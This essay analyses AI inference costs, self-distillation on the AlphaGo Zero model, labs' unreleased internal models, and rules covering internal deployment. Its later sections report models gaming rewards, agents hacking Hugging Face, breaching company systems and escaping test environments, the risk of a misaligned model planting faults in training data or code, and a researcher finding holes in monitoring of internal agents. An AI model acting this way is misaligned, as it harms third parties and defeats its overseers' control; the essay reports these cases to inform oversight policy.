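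In February 2025 Ord pointed out that this number determines how much a new model affects the world when it is first ready. If a developer reaches human-level ability by using 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million, which is still more than the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. Kidd expected frontier models to cost roughly 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed, which would reduce the figure to 300,000.

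One can also think of the copies as slower rather than fewer. With 100 times the inference, a system that would have worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person slows to between a tenth of human speed and human speed. That applies if the extra inference is one long chain of thought. If it consists of many attempts made in parallel, as in o3's run on ARC-AGI, the answer arrives just as quickly, but the attempts use more chips.

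Ord's other argument was about price. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared a human-level system that costs 10 cents an hour with one that costs $10,000. Companies would try to move all kinds of jobs to the cheaper system as soon as it appeared, but the expensive one might change very little for a while. Karnofsky's feedback loop, in which the earnings of AI copies pay for more copies, can't start until a copy earns more than it costs to run.

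Ord thought there might be a period when human-level systems existed but cost more to run than paying people to do the same work. Safety researchers could study them then, and governments could see what the systems could do before they were widely used. He suggested that a six-hour demonstration of superhuman intelligence for the United Nations General Assembly would be worth holding even at $1 million an hour. New groups would start using the systems one after another as the price fell, so how fast the price fell would determine how fast their use spread.

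### Could a company preview its next model?

Soon after o1 appeared, some people made a related argument about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. They argued that a company could run its current model with 100 times the inference to find out what a model trained with 100 times the compute could do.

Such a preview might make testing safer. A company usually discovers a new model's abilities just after training it, before teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The company could instead take an older model that had already passed its safety tests and ask it to design, but not build, a biological weapon. It would give the older model far more time to think than the next model would normally get. If the older model failed, the next one would probably fail too. The company would also be less likely to face several new dangers at once.

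Matching 100 times the training compute takes more than a hundredfold increase in inference. At Ord's exchange rate, it takes about 720 times as much (10^(2/0.7) ≈ 720). Pistillo and Villalobos expected the benefits to level off around there on most tasks, so the preview would extend about one GPT generation ahead.

Extra inference also can't make up for a model that is too weak. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would fail the AIME with any amount of inference, and the Pythia models solved none of Brown and colleagues' competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. If GPT-2 would fail because nobody trained it to reason at length, then some of the new ability comes from training that hasn't happened yet, and running the old model for longer can't reveal it.

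The AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test is a recent example. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in on every completed run. At the budgets the institute allowed, the older model's results gave no indication of what the newer ones could do. A much larger budget might have produced an occasional success, but the institute would have had to know in advance that the extra spending was worthwhile.

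A new method could also cut the cost suddenly. If researchers found a way to get the same results with a hundredth of the inference, they could immediately run a hundred times as many copies. One candidate is training a model on its own best outputs, and the expensive early systems might help researchers find a method that works. High running costs also encourage companies to buy more chips and build more power stations, which would be ready when the cheaper method arrived.

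Without such a jump, progress would be smoother but not necessarily slower. AI researchers often use "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes months or years instead of hours or days, and it may begin earlier than a sudden one would. Progress sped up after o1. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

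### How long does a hundredfold premium last?

How long a high price would delay wide use depends on how fast the price falls. The price per token is a misleading measure of this because reasoning models use so many tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. A model that writes 40 times as many tokens for each answer would cancel most of that 60-fold fall.

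Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, with price data from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value. If it falls by a factor of f each year, a hundredfold premium disappears in

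log(100) ÷ log(f) years

The table applies this to their estimates and to Ruiloba Portilla's more cautious one.

| Performance held fixed | Annual fall in price | Years until 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.8 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 3.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, highest scores only | 31-fold | 1.3 |
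| GPQA Diamond, lowest scores only | 1.7-fold | 8.7 |
| Broad index of tests (Ruiloba Portilla) | 27-fold | 1.4 |

Most of the estimates imply a wait of one to three years. The software figure is very uncertain, because it comes from 13 data points and its error range includes the possibility that prices rose. Prices fell fastest for the highest scores, which are the most relevant to the first highly capable systems.

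Other evidence fits these rates. In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, although each token cost more. The total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $2,000 two years later. If prices fell tenfold a year, it would cost $500.

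Prices may not keep falling this fast. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't be good general agents, however well a developer distills them. Heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the measured price drop may overstate the real one. Ord expects prices to stop falling eventually, possibly while the best systems are still too expensive for almost every task.

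A falling price doesn't always mean that a company can run more copies, either. Part of the fall comes from competition, which cuts profit margins without making chips do more work. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked separately at open-weight models, which any provider can host and which should sell for close to what they cost to run. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. The researchers attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and most of the rest to cheaper hardware.

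Developers are also buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If each year the cost of a task falls 4.6-fold and the budget for running models grows fourfold, the company can do about 18 times as many tasks of the same difficulty. At that rate, it would make up for a hundredfold reduction in the number of copies it can run in about 19 months. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take almost as long to come into force.

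A system can replace people once it costs less than they do, even if its price hasn't fallen 100-fold. If it starts at $10,000 an hour and competes with software engineers who cost $120 an hour, its price has to fall 83-fold. That would take a little under two years if the price fell tenfold each year, or two years and nine months if it fell fivefold each year.

### Did the best performance become more expensive?

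The price of any given score was falling, but the cost of getting the best available score was rising, by between 3-fold and 18-fold a year according to Gundlach and colleagues. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record-setting model costs ten times as much to run as the previous one.

Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending. Spending mattered much less on the mathematics and software tests, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of inference. Only five to seven models set records on each test, so the rate of increase is a rough estimate.

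The cost also rose from a very low base. Running all of SWE-bench Verified came to cost thousands of dollars with some models, a heavy burden for a university lab. But the test has about 500 software issues, so each attempted repair cost only several dollars, far less than an engineer would charge. Whether the first highly capable systems cost too much depends on how their cost compares with human wages, not just on the upward trend.

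### AI and human costs on the same tasks

In December 2025 Ord tried to make that comparison for AI agents. He used a chart from METR, a research group that measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The chart plotted each model's time horizon against the spending allowed per task, and Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly rate.

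| Worker | Cheapest hourly rate | Hourly rate near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | n/a |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

On tasks near the limit of its ability, o3 cost almost three times as much as a person and still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. If that continued, the task lengths in METR's trend would exceed those that models could handle economically. Ord stressed that he had data on only a few models. The prices for OpenAI's newer models were also estimates based on o1, which was unusually expensive.

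A later reanalysis of METR's data, with more models, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When a model completed a task about as long as its time horizon, the run typically cost around 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share did not rise as models improved. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every three months.

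The two results differ mainly because of how Ord calculated the hourly rate. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon. The budget has to be large enough for those long tasks, but Ord divided it by the shorter horizon. For example, GPT-5's successful runs on one-to-two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length.

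The 3% figure probably understates what a customer would pay, because it counts only successes, and models tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks. If half the attempts fail and the failures cost as much as the successes, each success costs 6% of the human price. Someone also has to check which attempts worked, and ten minutes of an engineer's time costs $20, much more than the cost of GPT-5's work.

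Ord's method better estimates the cost of a task that a model can only just do, while the reanalysis better estimates the cost of ordinary use. On present evidence, agents have mostly cost less than people as soon as they could do a job at all. With the cheaper of the two Astra models, the AI Security Institute's median break-in cost $168, as much as 84 minutes of an engineer's time at METR's rate.

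Nobody yet knows how much a system that matches people in every kind of work will cost to run. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A system that does may need far more inference per task than today's agents, in which case Ord's expensive early period could still happen.

### Hundreds of agents at once

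Companies can already run reasoning agents in large numbers. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that a researcher who had worked on a similar unpublished finding thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

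The agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work for one person. At 200 agents per eight-chip server, as in the earlier example, the search would need five servers and cost about $2,500 at $24 an hour per server. If Claude needs ten times as much hardware as the model in that example, the search would cost $25,000 and occupy 400 chips. Paying engineers $120 an hour for the same number of hours would cost $2.4 million, although an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's.

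On the higher estimate, the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could have run nearly 3,000 such searches at once, with about 2.8 million agents in total. That is in the range of Amodei's "millions", even though these agents reason at length. Karnofsky and Amodei counted only the hardware that trained the model, but a leading company now has many more chips than it needs for one training run.

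The worldwide supply is growing too, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Longer reasoning still reduces how many tasks those chips can complete, but the number of agents a company can run is no longer small enough to be reassuring by itself.

### Who can afford the best answers?

When performance depends on inference, people who pay more can get better answers. Before reasoning models, anyone could use the best AI system available for $20 a month, which Ord compared to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. OpenAI then introduced a tier at ten times the price for customers who wanted the most inference.

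Developers who pay by the token face a much wider range of prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* lists input prices from $0.01 per million tokens for some small models to $150 for o1-pro, a 15,000-fold difference. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the best performance keeps getting more expensive, access to it may become concentrated among a small group of rich users and organisations.

Falling prices limit how long any particular advantage lasts. If prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, an answer that costs ten times what an ordinary customer can afford becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. But by then richer customers can buy something better, so a gap remains. A year's lead could matter a great deal in finance, hacking or politics.

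Ord worried more about the AI companies and their governments than about wealthy customers. A company can use a million times the normal inference on a problem it cares about, with a model it doesn't sell. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that regulators need to know what the best internal systems can do, because a model could pass through the human range of ability inside a company without anyone outside finding out.

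## What if the inference compute is spent inside the lab?

Kidd expected high running costs to limit how widely companies could deploy their first highly capable systems. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in a January 2025 comment on Kidd's post that these costs are also a reason not to deploy such a system at all. A company can instead have the expensive model solve problems, train the next model on the solutions, and repeat. If the first model costs 1,000 times the usual amount to run, a better one may soon cost 100 times the usual amount, a later one ten times, and eventually one may cost less than usual.

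On this view, much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for o3. Whenever o1 found a right answer after a long search, OpenAI could remove the dead ends and train o3 on what remained. Customers would mostly get small, cheap models derived from private ones, and outsiders might never see the intermediate steps. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had bothered to release o1-pro, which used even more inference compute.

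Generating the data would take little compute by a large lab's standards. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier examples makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. That takes about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute that trained the model. With the same compute, the lab could give a million customers ten answers a day with this much reasoning for about a day and a half.

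### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

Branwen's precedent was AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Jones used for Hex. Ord explained the same idea with its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI lab DeepMind built to play Go. He called the process iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification uses extra inference to get better results from a model, and distillation here means training a model to produce those results without the extra inference.

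Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates how good each move is and who will win. Its weights are random at first, so its estimates are worthless.
2. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network's estimates to decide which lines to explore. This search usually finds much stronger moves than the network would pick alone.
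3. Training adjusts the network so that its first impressions come closer to the results of the search.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play. Its better estimates make the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

In the third step, training reduces this quantity, plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large:

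loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each possible move, π is the probability the search assigned to it and p is the probability the network assigned to it.

DeepMind ran the process twice. In the first run, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. At the end of the three-day run, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games, or 1,160 rounds of 25,000. It produced the ratings that Ord cites for AlphaGo Zero.

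| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) with search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. A gap of 2,130 points means odds of more than 100,000 to one, so the finished program still played far better with search. But the network had learned enough from its own searches that without search, evaluating each position only once, it came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, an older program that searched using 176 graphics chips.

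Kidd and Branwen could both be right. The best available performance may always need a lot of inference, but any given level of performance needs less as models are trained on what the search found. Branwen compared search to a stimulant, which raises a model's score at once but soon stops helping, after which further improvement requires a better model.

### Why language is harder than Go

AlphaGo Zero was given the complete rules of Go, so it could compute the position any move would lead to. Every game ended with a definite winner, and playing against itself gave it an opponent of its own strength at every stage.

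Language models have something similar only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody can score a legal argument or a research plan that way. One reader of Branwen's comment objected that if a model judges the work, the cycle can't produce models that go beyond what the judge knows. Ord suggested generating many essays, editing them heavily, and keeping those that seemed most original, insightful and accurate, but this also depends on the judge.

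A faulty checker does more harm in training than in a single search, because if a wrong answer passes, the next model learns to produce more like it. Models also get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, as Mills (2026) explained in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could raise its score only by winning.

Ord listed several other ways the process might fail with language models. It might level off quickly, need a larger model at each step, take too long per round, require years of engineering, or work only in fields such as mathematics and coding. In October 2025 he added that nobody had yet seen a lab use the process successfully on a language model, which he took as a reason for caution.

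Whether that was true depends on how strictly one defines the process. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from the better of its own attempts, much as AlphaGo Zero did. But its answers grew longer, while distillation in Ord's sense should make long reasoning unnecessary. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs also learned to write out their reasoning.

Newer models seem to need less reasoning for the same result. GPT-5.2, for example, matched o4-mini on FrontierMath with about an eighth of the tokens. Outsiders can't tell how much of that reduction came from training on earlier models' solutions and how much from better pre-training.

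### What the labs do with their private models

Branwen's own example was probably wrong, since it was the rumour about Claude 3.5 Opus and Sonnet that Amodei denied.

Anthropic's later disclosures fit the prediction better. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that staff used the model heavily for coding, "data generation" and other work by agents, although most customers could not buy it. In August it described a somewhat stronger model, Model 2, that staff used in the same ways. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But "data generation" is vague, and Anthropic did not disclose how much of the data went into training later models or how much it improved them.

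Anthropic gave a different reason from Branwen's for keeping Model 2 private, telling Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the company might also consider the model too dangerous, too specialised, or too useful to competitors.

Companies have also treated serving customers as a worthwhile use of compute. About half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025. People replying to Branwen had pointed out that users supply new problems and expose a model's weaknesses, and that a public release attracts investors. A company that sells nothing would also struggle to pay for chips.

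### How far ahead are the private models?

Developers can have a model weeks or months before the public does. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. For GPT-5 they could find only a three-week period of outside testing, and the full period may have been longer. Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, and even then only selected partners got access.

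A model that is only a few weeks ahead on a general measure can be much better at a particular task. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of capabilities, which thezvi put at about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers. An outsider who saw only the general index would have missed most of the improvement in the skill that matters most for building the next model.

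By November 2026 the gap between unreleased and public models seems to have grown. Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and some thought training should stop. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

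Anonymous employees can't show how large the gap is, but the companies have published some of what their private models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

Branwen predicted something close to this, but mostly for a different reason. Branwen expected companies to hold models back because they had a better use for the compute, whereas the employees who spoke to Mills wanted to hold models back because they could not control them.

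Keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were in internal testing and had also breached the company's own systems. Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped from test environments. In Anthropic's evaluations, according to thezvi, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

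Using models to produce training data adds another danger. Delaney and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, or an employee with bad intentions, could plant faults in synthetic data, in the tests used for reinforcement learning, or in the training code. The next model could then inherit the faults and pass them on, and the company might struggle to detect them.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

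Ord feared that if labs repeated the cycle quickly enough, AI could improve much faster without anyone outside knowing. Officials would not be able to tell whether they needed emergency measures. The public would not be able to try the best models, so support for regulation would build more slowly, and the eventual release would be more of a shock.

AI now does a large share of the work at Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its own software in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview increased their productivity fourfold on average, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. OpenAI's researchers have used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later versions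 of Codex.

Research as a whole has not sped up nearly as much. In August, Anthropic thought that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two figures are compatible if AI helps with only part of the work. If it makes a share p of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

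1 ÷ (1 − p + p/4)

Research goes 1.6 times as fast when p is one-half, and twice as fast only when p reaches two-thirds. Faster coding doesn't shorten some parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a limited supply of chips.

In September, Anthropic judged that its new Claude Fable 5.1 was still well below the level of its human researchers and was speeding up research in line with the existing trend. That is real acceleration, but nothing like the progress of AlphaGo Zero, which took 36 hours to go from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The judgement may already be out of date, since Mills's sources described later breakthroughs, including in AI research, that had shocked the companies' own staff.

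Ord's worry about how much outsiders would know has held up better than the comparison with AlphaGo Zero. Nearly all these figures come from one company reporting on itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Even someone with complete access to a company's test results might therefore be unable to tell how fast its models are improving.

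### Which rules reach a model that is never released?

Ord also saw a gap in the EU's AI Act. Inference used in training counts towards the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a model that went through many rounds of this process would probably cross it. But he read the Act as requiring oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market, so the company could keep improving it in private until then.

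Delaney and colleagues found the law less clear than that. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from developing and using them, but doesn't specify whether a company's internal use counts. The Code of Practice goes further for the companies that signed it:

- Its definition of "use" includes a company's use of its own model.
- Companies must consider whether a model could automate AI research.
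- They must guard against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage the company's work.
- They must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

The hard case is a model that only generates training data. The Commission counts the compute that model uses to generate private data toward the total for the released model trained on it. If the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, the AI Office could see that compute figure without receiving a report on the model that produced the data.

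California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and send the state a summary of its assessments of these catastrophic risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical wording.

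So Ord's claim that duties begin when a model goes on the market no longer holds for the largest American developers. But the duties are light. Delaney and colleagues point out that the two state laws require a company to describe its plan and follow it, but set no minimum standard for it. A private model below the laws' compute threshold could also fall outside them, even if it did much of a lab's research.

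Three months is also a long gap between summaries, because OpenAI's internal use of coding agents would grow eightfold in that time at its recent rate. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and thezvi noted that the company had volunteered much of the information in it.

Federal policy offers less. The June 2026 executive order provides for early access, which doesn't help if the company never plans to release the model. The draft SAFE AI Act would work better in that case because its evaluators would be inside the company.

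Charnock and colleagues say that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a company must disclose about its internal models. They propose that developers report how long their models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also propose reporting the share of internal inference that goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research. Outsiders could take a sharp rise in that share as a warning that a company was automating its research.

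Publishing that figure might also push rivals to automate faster, so Charnock and colleagues would let companies give the details privately to regulators or independent evaluators. To show the value of outside access, they cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.
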